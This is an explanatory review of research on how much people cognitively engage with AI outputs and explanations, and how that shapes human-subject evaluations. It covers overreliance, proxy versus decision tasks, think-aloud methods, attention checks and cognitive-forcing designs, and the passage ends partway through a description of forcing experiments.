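# Cognitive engagement with AI explanations and outputs, and its effect on human-subject evaluation

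## What cognitive engagement is and how it changes a test score

Cognitive engagement, in research on how people use artificial intelligence, is the mental effort a person puts into understanding and checking what an AI shows them, rather than just seeing or using it. It matters in human-subject evaluations, which are tests of an AI system whose results depend on what human participants do, decide or report. For example, a hospital may test whether doctors diagnose better with a program's advice, or a software company may test whether customers prefer one chatbot to another. The same system can score differently depending on how many participants think through what they see and how many skip over it.

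Suppose that, in a test of an email tool, a person is invited to a school reunion on a date when they will be away. They tap a button, a language model (a program trained to produce text) drafts a warm reply accepting the invitation, and they glance at the draft and send it. Judges rating the reply as a piece of writing would probably give it high marks, but a researcher checking whether it gave the right answer would mark it wrong. The error is due partly to the model, which had no information about the sender's plans, and partly to the sender, who knew they would be away but didn't check the draft. A more careful sender would have corrected the same draft, and the researcher would have marked the reply right.

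Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, ran a study very close to this. On their own phones, 126 people each answered nine emails. They wrote three by hand, three with a full-reply generator like those in commercial email apps, and three with a new interface that let them respond to an email sentence by sentence. Each email came with a briefing for the participant, which the model never received. The one for the reunion email specified a date on which the participant was unavailable. With the full-reply generator, participants accepted 72% of first drafts and then spent 0.28 minutes on average, about 17 seconds, on the screen where they could edit before sending. (That understates their reading, since they also spent 1.31 minutes on the screen where they prompted the model and saw its draft.)

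Across both AI interfaces, participants had the model generate 83 replies with no input of their own. Of these, 49% missed a key point of the briefing, compared with 13% of the emails people wrote by hand. Participants chose when to skip the input, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Someone in a hurry, for example, might also write a worse email by hand. Still, in each of those failures the participant had the missing fact, which the model did not, and sent the reply anyway. The 49% therefore depends on both the model and its users, and it would fall without any change to the model if participants compared every draft with the briefing.

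Something similar happens outside the laboratory. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, gave members on its more expensive plans a one-click tool for writing cover letters. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) estimated editing time by measuring how long workers took to submit a letter after clicking the tool. They found that workers sent most AI drafts with little or no change. A given worker tended to do better with the drafts they had spent longer editing. This is only a correlation, and people may well put more effort into applying for jobs that suit them.

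### What the term covers

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, proposed borrowing the term "cognitive engagement" from the learning sciences, where it describes how hard students work to understand their material. They contrasted people who simply follow an AI's recommendations with people who examine them critically and compare them with what they already know. The second group should be able to reject information that conflicts with their knowledge, and to revise that knowledge when the information is good.

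Learning researchers disagree about whether engagement is a fixed trait of the student or depends on the task. People do differ in stable ways. One such difference is need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. But Gajos and Mamykina also point to work in which searching the internet or arguing with classmates produced more engagement than listening to a lecture. If the task even partly determines engagement, then so does the experimenter who designs the task, which makes it harder to generalise from an experiment to ordinary use.

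Cognitive engagement is easy to confuse with attention and effort. Attention is narrower. An eye tracker can show that someone looked at every line of a draft, even if they never compared it with their calendar. Effort is broader, and is best thought of as the work a task requires of someone. Two people can make the same check with very different amounts of effort because one of them knows the subject, and a person can put plenty of effort into something other than checking, such as typing on a small keyboard.

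*Explainable AI* (XAI) methods accompany a model's output with information meant to show why the model produced it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of XAI user studies, lists mental demand and engagement as separate evaluation goals. Researchers mostly assessed mental demand by asking participants about it. For engagement, the survey describes a study that used logs of what people did on the interface.

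Software companies also use "engagement" to mean how often people open an app and how long they stay, which they measure with activity logs. Someone who sends forty AI-written emails a day without reading them is highly engaged in this sense but hardly engaged cognitively.

Trust and reliance need careful interpretation because experiments often report them as if they were conclusive. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They treat trust as an attitude, the belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as the observable behaviour of taking or leaving the advice. The two don't always match, since a person may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one highly just because it tends to agree with them.

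Cognitive engagement is distinct from trust. People may check the sums of a colleague they trust, or approve work they doubt because it is late in the day. Gajos and Mamykina designed their experiments to separate engagement from trust. They used a simulated AI, a scripted system that participants believed was real, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. It was always right, so following it was never a mistake, and they took what participants learned as a sign of engagement.

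Once reliance is set against the correct answer, it splits in three:

- *Overreliance* is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, as the reunion guest did.
- *Underreliance* is rejecting an output that is right.
- *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the correct outputs and rejecting the wrong ones.

A person can fall into any of these categories without thinking. Somebody who accepts everything from an AI that is right 95% of the time relies on it appropriately in 95% of cases. Raees and Papangelis call this merely complying with the system, and they favour a stricter definition that requires a person to be able to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. A participant who gives the same answer as the AI may also have known the answer already rather than followed the advice, so many experimenters now record a first answer before showing the advice.

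### How the question reached language models

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) were the first to study cognitive engagement closely. They typically attached explanations to the outputs of opaque models, and over several years they found that people did not always use these explanations as the designers hoped. In *Who's Thinking?*, published a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Datta and Dickerson (2023) argued that people evaluating language models would soon face the same problem. Evaluation then focused mostly on the outputs, such as their accuracy or their robustness to altered inputs. Datta and Dickerson wanted evaluators to adopt three focus areas from XAI: mental models, use case utility and cognitive engagement.

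A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a technology works. For example, a pedestrian may press the button at a crossing, believing that it brings the signal sooner, in a city where the button does nothing. A user who believes a chatbot is always right makes a similar mistake, with worse consequences. Use case utility is whether the output helps people do what they set out to do. Good output may not be enough to ensure this. An early user study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, found that it did not necessarily make programmers faster or more successful.

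Their argument for cognitive engagement is that thinking takes effort and people avoid it where they can. Almost everyone accepts user agreements without reading them, for example. In XAI, the same habit had led data scientists to examine explanations superficially and then trust faulty models too much. Language models should make this worse, they argued, partly because there is more output to review. A person might properly review a single generated email but may not do so when every email is generated. Models can also be confidently wrong, and a fluent, assured answer gives the reader little reason to stop and question it. They therefore asked researchers to document how far users engage with outputs and how this affects behaviour. They also suggested trying cognitive forcing, a kind of design that interrupts quick acceptance, for example by asking for the person's own answer first.

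The position paper is five pages long and presents no new data. It draws on earlier evidence, some of which fits its argument better than the rest. The XAI studies do support the claim that trained people skim explanations. The paper also cites Japanese railway staff, who cut their errors by nearly 85% by pointing at important information and calling it out, but that result comes from railway work, not from people reviewing AI output. The paper does not answer its central question, which is how often and how deeply people will review a generated email.

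Datta and Dickerson's paper is best read as a reasonable forecast from a neighbouring field, because the lesson from XAI may not carry over fully to language models. They note that XAI users were largely technical practitioners, while anyone may use a chatbot, which would tend to make their worry greater. Another difference would tend to reduce it. People can ignore an explanation and still read the answer it belongs to, but a drafted email is the answer and goes out under the sender's name, and most senders will at least look at it. The paper's claim that language models, like explanations, typically have no ground truth to measure against is also truer of a note to a client than of a calculation, which anyone with the right answer can mark. Two years later, the email study by Zindulka and colleagues partly answered whether the lesson carries over, for one kind of task.

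### Fast and slow thinking

Much of this literature describes quick acceptance and careful checking in terms of dual-process theory, the idea that people think in a fast way and a slow way. In the version that Evans and Stanovich (2013) set out in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, rapid autonomous processes (Type 1) produce a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning (Type 2) intervenes. Type 2 reasoning relies heavily on working memory and lets people think about hypothetical situations. Daniel Kahneman's names for the pair, System 1 and System 2, are better known. Critics object that the division is too simple. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argued that the leading accounts of how people switch from fast to slow thinking assume that fast thinking cannot produce some responses, and found no solid ground for that assumption.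 Other critics doubt that mental processes fall into two types at all. Defenders reply that there is no single dual-process theory to refute, and that critics often attack versions few theorists now hold. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, treat the usual contrasts (fast and slow, automatic and controlled, unconscious and conscious) as broad tendencies. They add that fast thinking can carry an expert's good judgement, while slow thinking sometimes only finds reasons for what a person already believed. How quickly a person accepts an answer is therefore weak evidence of whether they thought about it or checked it.

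Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, admit that the two-system picture of thinking is simplistic, but add a third system, artificial cognition, which takes place outside the brain. They study what they call cognitive surrender, where a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where a person deliberately hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on adapted items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some had the option of using a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some items correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right,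 and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern the behavioural signature of surrender. Wharton Executive Education (2026), presenting the work to managers, reports the larger claim that the third system now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but short puzzles are weak evidence for so broad a claim. Even the narrower reading needs some caution, because accuracy falls both when people never check a wrong answer and when they check it but miss the mistake. The 15-point drop alone does not distinguish these two cases. Some arithmetic shows how much the difference matters.

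### A small model of checking

The model below is an original illustration. Its numbers are invented and come from no study.

An AI answers a long series of questions and is right with probability *a*. A participant checks a share *e* of the answers, called the checking rate, and accepts the rest without checking. When the participant checks a right answer, they keep it with probability *k* and otherwise replace it with a wrong one. When they check a wrong answer, they correct it with probability *c* and otherwise accept it.

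The participant leaves a share 1 − *e* of the answers unchecked, and these are right as often as the AI is. Among the answers they do check, the final answer is right either because a correct one survived, which has probability *ak*, or because the participant repaired a wrong one, which has probability (1 − *a*)*c*. Adding these up gives

accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*[*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*]

Overreliance is the chance that the participant accepts an answer when it is wrong. It equals 1 − *ec*, because the participant must both check and correct a wrong answer to avoid accepting it. Underreliance is *e*(1 − *k*).

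Now suppose the AI is right 75% of the time (*a* = 0.75), *k* is 0.95, and its answers can be explained in two ways. Explanation A is long and thorough. People work through it for only 20% of the answers, but when they do, they correct 80% of the AI's errors. Explanation B is a single line that exposes only half of the errors, but people use it to check 60% of the answers.

| | Checking rate | Accuracy | Overreliance |
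|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary use | 20% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| B, ordinary use | 60% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A, everyone must check | 100% | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| B, everyone must check | 100% | 0.84 | 0.50 |

People do better with B in ordinary use, but in a study that requires them to check every answer, they do better with A, and by a wider margin. Both results are valid, because the study with compulsory checking measures how much an explanation helps people who use it, while a study of ordinary use measures how much it helps people who are free to ignore it. A company makes a mistake if it treats the first kind of study as evidence about ordinary use and ships A. Researchers have seen rankings reverse this way with real participants too. The ranking can also reverse without compulsory checking. If B's readers stay at 60%, A moves ahead once its readers check about a third of the answers, which could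 easily happen in a supervised session.

It may seem from this that more checking is always better. It isn't. Moving from no checking to full checking changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *a*(1 − *k*)

where the first term is the errors people catch and the second is the right answers they spoil. Checking raises accuracy only if the first is larger. With explanation A and an AI that is right 75% of the time, the terms are 0.20 and 0.0375, so checking pays handsomely. Make the AI right 99% of the time and leave *k* and *c* alone, and they become 0.008 and 0.0495. There are now very few errors to catch and a great many good answers to second-guess, and a participant who checks everything brings accuracy *down* from 0.99 to about 0.95. The break-even point for these values is an AI that is right about 94% of the time.

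Overreliance improves all the while. In the 99% case it drops from 1 with no checking to 0.20 with full checking, even as accuracy gets worse. A researcher who reported only overreliance would count the extra checking as a success, and one who reported only accuracy would count it as a failure, on the same data. Which of them is right depends on what the errors cost. Here checking everything is still worthwhile if letting an AI error through does more than about six times the harm of spoiling a right answer, as it might with a drug dose and probably would not with a film recommendation. (This leaves out the participant's time. Whether people are sensible to skip checks, given what checks cost them, is a separate question.)

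The model also shows why acceptance data alone cannot settle what Shaw and Nave's participants were doing. With AI accuracy still at 75%, suppose one group checks 20% of answers and corrects 80% of the errors it examines, with *k* at 0.95. Another checks 80% of answers and corrects only 20% of the errors it examines, with *k* at 0.9875. Both groups end with accuracy of 0.78, overreliance of 0.84 and underreliance of 0.01. The first group corrects most of the errors it examines but seldom checks, so it needs a reason to check more often. The second group checks often but misses most errors, so urging it to think harder will do very little, while a better explanation might help a lot. Telling the groups apart requires some measure of the checking itself.

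The model's most important simplification is that participants choose at random which answers to check, whereas real people are more likely to check an answer that looks odd. In the 99% case, if participants check half of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones, the errors they catch add 0.004 to accuracy and the right answers they spoil subtract about 0.0025, so accuracy rises slightly instead of falling. But this works only if wrong answers look different from right ones, and Datta and Dickerson complained that language models' false statements sound just as confident as their true ones.

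## Experiments that change what participants are asked to do

Researchers can change how much people check an AI's output by changing what they ask participants to do. In a proxy task, participants take a substitute test that they supposedly cannot do without attending to the AI, such as looking at a map and predicting which route a navigation app will pick. In a decision task, participants make the real decision and may use or ignore the AI. For example, drivers using the same app to get to the airport for a flight can follow the arrow while thinking about something else.

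Proxy tasks are popular in explainable AI, partly because realistic tasks take more time and money. A common one is forward simulation, in which a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveyed 97 user studies of explanations. By its classification, 25 tested people's understanding objectively, with methods such as forward simulation, and about 20 measured how well people performed with the AI's help. Only five did both, so there have been few chances to see whether the two kinds of test agree.

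### The meal experiments

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of task directly. They built a simulated AI that judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. It misjudged a quarter of the 24 plates. Each decision came with one of two kinds of explanation, which the researchers called inductive and deductive. Inductive explanations, which go from cases to a pattern, showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar and left people to work out what the plates had in common. Deductive explanations, which apply general facts about food to a particular plate, listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. One list named avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets, and one set of examples showed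 that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

In the proxy task, participants saw a plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, other participants saw the same plates without the true fat content and judged it themselves. The analysis covered 183 people in the proxy task and 102 in the decision task. Of those 102, 65 got the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 got the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who got explanations, in either task, saw one kind for 12 plates and a second kind for the other 12.

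| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision task: examples | Decision task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share preferring this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Participant correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Preferences reversed. Most people in the proxy task preferred the AI that gave examples, and most people in the decision task preferred the one that listed ingredients. Trust reversed too, though by small amounts. (In the bottom row, "correct" means predicting the AI's answer in the proxy task and judging the meal correctly in the decision task.)

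The second finding comes from the decision task alone. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% of the time with ingredient lists, yet they trusted the lists more and preferred them. When the AI was right, they scored 78% and 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the explanation participants preferred would therefore have left more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

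The study shows that preferences in a proxy task may not carry over to a decision task, but not that a proxy task leads designers to worse products, since the vote in the proxy task would have picked the better kind of explanation. Examples also had only a modest advantage overall. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, accuracy works out to about 74% with examples and 73% with lists. People without AI scored 46%, and those who got recommendations without explanations scored 68%, so both kinds of explanation seem to have helped. Even so, participants with explanations did no better than the AI would have done alone.

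Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up. They report in one sentence, without giving figures, that the main results were again statistically significant. This makes a fluke less likely, although the same team ran the repeats and used the same meals.

### Does engagement explain the reversal?

Buçinca and colleagues' explanation is that people avoid hard thinking when they can, and that the ingredient lists required more of it than the examples. Participants in the proxy task rated the lists as slightly more mentally demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), and 61% said the lists took more thought. If the proxy task forced everyone to study the explanations, people would prefer the easier kind. In the decision task they could skip the lists and accept the recommendation, which would explain the errors they missed. The researchers add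 that a demanding explanation may have made the AI seem more competent.

This is plausible, but the researchers inferred engagement from participants' answers and ratings. They asked about mental demand only in the proxy task, so they have no rating of how demanding the lists felt to the people thought to have skipped them.

Participants could also do well on the proxy task without looking at the explanations. The task displayed the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always predicted the true answer would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64%. When the AI was wrong, they predicted its answer only about 40% of the time and gave the true answer in the other 60% of cases. They may have read the true answer off the screen, or they may have studied the explanations and missed the AI's mistake. Either way, the task did not force anyone to engage with the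 explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered forward-simulation study, gave participants less opportunity to ignore them. Its participants had no knowledge of the subject or visual intuition to rely on, and had to predict the AI's decision from the explanation in 20 test trials.

The decision-task results also suggest that people didn't skip the lists. The question had only two answers, so being right when the AI was wrong meant rejecting its recommendation. People with ingredient lists rejected 48% of the wrong recommendations and only 19% of the right ones. Their own knowledge of food probably doesn't explain this, because people without the AI did no better than guessing, so they must have been getting something from the lists. They may have read the lists less often than the examples, or they may have read both equally often but found mistakes harder to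 spot in a list than in four photographs. In the checking-rate model, these are different problems with different remedies, and the meal data cannot distinguish between them.

The preference might also have changed for a simpler reason. A list of ingredients is more useful to someone who has to estimate how much fat is in a meal than to someone who already has the figure on the screen. People might therefore prefer different explanations in the two tasks even if they read every word in both.

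The tasks differed in smaller ways as well:

- The researchers ran them as separate experiments with separate samples, and paid $2 for about seven minutes of the proxy task but $5 for about ten minutes of the decision task.
- After every plate, proxy participants judged whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients, while decision participants rated how well they understood the recommendation.
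- The explanations in the decision task also gave away the AI's answer, which the proxy task had to hide.

Participants were asked after every plate whether they understood the recommendation, which was a fairly strong hint to read the explanation. The decision task may therefore have produced more engagement than ordinary use would.

Sampling error is a less convincing objection to the preference result. The share preferring examples was 25 percentage points higher in the proxy task, and a rough calculation from the sample sizes gives that gap a standard error of about 7 points. Participants were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation in the proxy task (64%), and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in the decision task either. A difference appeared only on the plates the AI got wrong, and each participant saw about three of those with each kind of explanation. So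 the experiments give good evidence that preferences can change with the task, weaker evidence that accuracy does, and only indirect evidence that engagement is the reason. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to a task, show the same information in both tasks, and record whether people opened the explanation.

### Proxy tasks for language models

Researchers now use the same kind of test on language models, usually under the name simulatability. In one version, counterfactual simulation, a person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model would answer an altered question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports such tests with both people and language models as predictors, and treats simulatability as a measure of how useful explanations are.

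Nobody seems to have repeated the meal comparison with a language model, giving people the same explanations in a proxy task and a decision task. The closest human evidence concerns the second finding, that people may not perform better with what they prefer. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people answered multi-step questions by following plans that language models had written. The researchers collected 4,388 plan attempts and 5,584 plan comparisons. People succeeded about as often with the plans they preferred as with those they didn't.

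Some researchers have taken people out of the proxy task altogether. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training a second model to predict the outputs of the first. The score for an explanation is

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

and it serves as an estimate of the explanation's usefulness to people. The justification is that simulatability correlates with how people evaluate explanations. But in the meal experiments, people's evaluations favoured the explanation that served them worse when the AI erred, so agreement with those evaluations is weak evidence of better decisions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises a further problem, which is that a language model in the predictor's role can bypass the explanation. A high score may then reflect how well the second model can guess the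 answer from the question alone. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations should remove some of this, but it still doesn't tell anyone whether a person would read the explanation.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of test, again with language models in place of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote prose explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then acted as judges, making 2,730 judgments across five tasks. In one task they estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the input data, the importance of each input and the forecasting model's performance record, and 39.2% when they also had a prose explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another task, where the inputs were unlike anything in the training data, the judges had to flag unreliable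 forecasts, and the explanations appeared to make them worse at it.

A researcher who ran only the first task would have concluded that the explanations were harmless, which shows the risk of relying on a single test. But the result is limited evidence about human engagement, because a language model processes its whole prompt every time, while a person can glance at a paragraph and move on.

Proxy tasks are still a reasonable way to reject bad explanations early. If an explanation doesn't help people predict a model's output when that is all they have to do, it probably won't help much when they are busy with something else. But proxy tasks are a poor way to rank the explanations that pass. The two meal explanations, for example, passed with identical scores.

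### Thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues also ran an in-person study to find out why people preferred one explanation to the other. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task and said what they were thinking as they made each choice. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. These results were similar to those of the proxy task, although the researchers had expected preferences to match those in the online decision task.

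The researchers inferred that thinking aloud had changed how people thought. People who have to comment on each decision will probably look at the explanation because they need something to say. On this view, thinking aloud, a standard method for observing engagement, also produces engagement and so works like cognitive forcing.

Eleven people is a very small sample. Even if people had no preference, eight or more out of eleven would choose the examples about 11% of the time. If the true share were 37%, as in the online decision task, that would happen only about 2% of the time, so the two groups probably did differ. But these participants were also better educated than a typical online sample and were recorded in a laboratory, and no comparable group did the task there in silence. Their results also don't perfectly match those from the proxy task. They said the examples made mistakes easier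 to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they had examples, the opposite of what happened online.

Most evidence from psychology suggests that thinking aloud does not affect how people perform a task. Ericsson and Simon proposed in 1980 that people can voice their thoughts during a task without becoming more or less accurate. Asking them to explain or justify their thoughts is more likely to affect performance, because they may have to come up with reasons they would not otherwise have considered. In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), Fox and colleagues combined 94 studies and found no evidence that simply asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour.

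*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a large experiment using the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The researchers assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to a control group that got no such instruction. On the same problems, those thinking aloud solved 49% and the control group solved 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud also made people slower (125 seconds per problem against 118), but it did not noticeably change which problems they found hard.

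These results are evidence against the idea that talking improves reasoning in general. They don't settle how talking affects people who are given AI explanations, because a player in the Game of 24 has to use all four numbers, whereas someone with an AI recommendation can ignore the explanation. Talking could lead people to read more without making them better at arithmetic. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), another think-aloud study of AI explanations, acknowledges that people may engage less when they are silent, especially if little is at stake. An experiment could easily test this by randomly assigning people to talk or stay silent and recording whether they open the explanation.

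Some chatbot users think aloud without being asked to, by typing out their reasoning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that how people converse with an AI is related to how well they later perform without it. According to the study, however, thinking aloud may be a sign that people were already engaged, in which case prompting everyone else to do it would add effort and no benefit. What users type also matters, because someone who types a guess and asks whether it's right may simply be given the answer, leaving most of the reasoning to the AI.

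### Attention checks

Most online experiments have to deal with inattentive participants. Buçinca and colleagues included common-sense questions such as "What color is the sky?" and used the answers to exclude 17 of 200 people from the proxy task and 11 of 113 from the decision task. The instructional manipulation check, a trickier question, comes from *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009). It looks like an ordinary survey question, for example about which sports a person plays, but the instructions above it tell participants to ignore it and do something else, such as typing "I read the instructions" in a box.

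People who have just spotted a trap question may well look out for traps in the next task. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, tested this in two online experiments by putting a trap question either before or after a reasoning task. The first experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of its puzzles, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and participants have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. Participants did better on the test if they had seen the trap question first. The same was true for probability problems in the second experiment.

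Later studies found that the effect doesn't extend to every kind of question. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, gave about 1,200 people questions known to produce distorted answers. For example, people tend to favour the first option in a list. Seeing the trap question first changed only one of these distortions, in a question about how important television was to people's leisure time. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, likewise found that attention checks did not change how 816 people answered a questionnaire about their behaviour at work.

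Neither study repeated the reasoning tasks, so these were not failed replications. Together, the results suggest that trap questions make people more careful about problems with a tempting wrong answer but have little effect on their opinions or self-descriptions. A fluent but mistaken answer from an AI is also tempting, and the chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave used puzzles adapted from the same reflection test. A trap question at the start of such a study could therefore make participants catch more of the AI's errors than they normally would, without changing their trust ratings. This is a prediction, because none of the attention-check experiments involved an AI.

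Moving the check to the end prevents it from influencing earlier answers, but excluding people who fail it can bias the comparison between groups. Suppose one group reads long explanations and another reads short ones. The long explanations tire people out, so more of that group fail the check. Once the researcher drops them, the remaining readers of the long explanations are unusually patient, which makes those explanations look better than they are.

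### Whom to leave out

There are good reasons to exclude careless participants. Someone who never reads an explanation can't respond to it, so inattention tends to push the measured effect of a treatment towards zero, as *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* explains. Inattention can also create effects that aren't there, which is the concern of *Careless Responding*. Suppose a survey asks how often people take medical advice from an AI and how often they have lost money by using one, and nearly everyone who reads the questions answers "never" to both. Careless participants answer at random, so they report a fair amount of each. The combined data will then show a false correlation between taking medical advice from an AI and losing money by using one.

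Roth and Yakobi (2024), in *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?*, found practical benefits from excluding participants who fail attention checks. In five online studies with 1,519 people, participants chose repeatedly between options and learned from the outcomes. The results of three earlier laboratory studies replicated among participants who passed a simple attention check, but not among those who failed.

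Exclusion mattered less in a much larger analysis, *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025), which covered 66 datasets from online experiments with 194,433 respondents in total. Forty percent failed the attention checks, but dropping them raised the average treatment effect only from 0.05 to 0.06, and 57 of the 66 effects were statistically significant either way. Those who failed still showed an average effect of 0.02, which means many of them must have been paying some attention.

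The most effective checks asked respondents what they had just read in the experiment. Trap questions did not separate people who responded to the treatment from people who didn't. This is partly to be expected, because dropping the people who missed the treatment leaves a group in which it had a better chance to work. In a study of AI explanations, a check like this keeps the people who read the explanation, so the results describe only readers, even if anyone could have done the original decision task without reading.

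Some people fail attention checks for reasons other than inattention. *Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension* describes an eye-tracking study in which all 21 participants passed a short check but six failed a long one. Some of those six spent more time and effort reading the long check than other participants did, so they had probably misunderstood it.

Whether an AI evaluation should exclude participants who fail a check depends on how they would behave outside the study. Suppose 40% of participants fail, and they examine 10% of the AI's answers while everyone else examines 60%. The whole sample then examines 40% of answers, and the sample after exclusions examines 60%. If the people who failed were rushing through a dull survey for money, but would be as careful as anyone with their own email, 60% is the better estimate of ordinary use. If they also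 rush through their own email, 40% is the better estimate, and the researcher has excluded the people most likely to miss the AI's mistakes.

Researchers can't tell these people apart with an attention check, but they can at least exclude people who didn't understand the task, keep those who understood it but ignored the AI's explanation, and report results with and without exclusions.

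## Experiments that make participants think before they accept an answer

Researchers can make it harder for participants to skip over an AI's output, instead of excluding those who do. Cognitive forcing does this at the moment of decision. An "Are you sure?" box is a weak version, because people soon learn to click through it. A stronger version withholds the AI's answer until participants have given their own.

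### Origins in medical diagnosis

The idea of a forcing function comes from medicine. Doctors who miss a diagnosis often have the knowledge they need but put the evidence together badly, for example by settling on the first explanation that seems to fit. Medical schools can teach them about such mistakes, but they may not remember the lesson on the ward. A forcing function, which doesn't rely on memory, may be a checklist, a compulsory pause before the diagnosis becomes final, or a request to rule out an alternative. For example, a doctor about to send a patient home with indigestion might first have to write down why it isn't a heart attack.

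*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes more mixed results. A mnemonic checklist helped medical students with written cases, but in another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors. That study tested training, so it isn't direct evidence against prompts shown on screen at the moment of decision.

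### Three ways to interrupt acceptance

Buçinca and colleagues tried three such designs with AI advice. Participants saw photographs of meals, each with one ingredient that contained far more carbohydrate than the rest. They chose which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with, aiming for a low-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten. Someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

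The advice came from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient. For example, it might miss the rice in a curry and suggest replacing the carrots. Participants could see the list of ingredients the AI had recognised, so they had a fair chance of noticing the error if they compared the list with the photograph.

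Some participants saw the advice immediately, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four possible swaps. One version of this ordinary design also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same kind of explanation but changed when people saw it:

- With advice on request, people saw nothing from the AI until they pressed a button.
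- With own answer first, they made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- With the wait, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds. The researchers hoped they would use the time to form a guess.

Another condition had no AI. Each participant worked with two designs, with 12 scored meals per design, and the AI was wrong about three of each 12.

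The researchers recruited 260 people online and excluded 49 who answered more than 55% of questions by choosing to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. They excluded another 12 who had seen only designs from a separate exploratory part of the study, leaving 199. The 49 were nearly a fifth of recruits, which is a lot to exclude, but they had all scored zero and almost certainly weren't thinking about the meals. The results therefore describe people who made at least some effort.

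| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made the AI's whole wrong swap | n/a | 30% | 26% |

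(People without AI saw no wrong advice, so their "AI was wrong" figures are for the same meals.)

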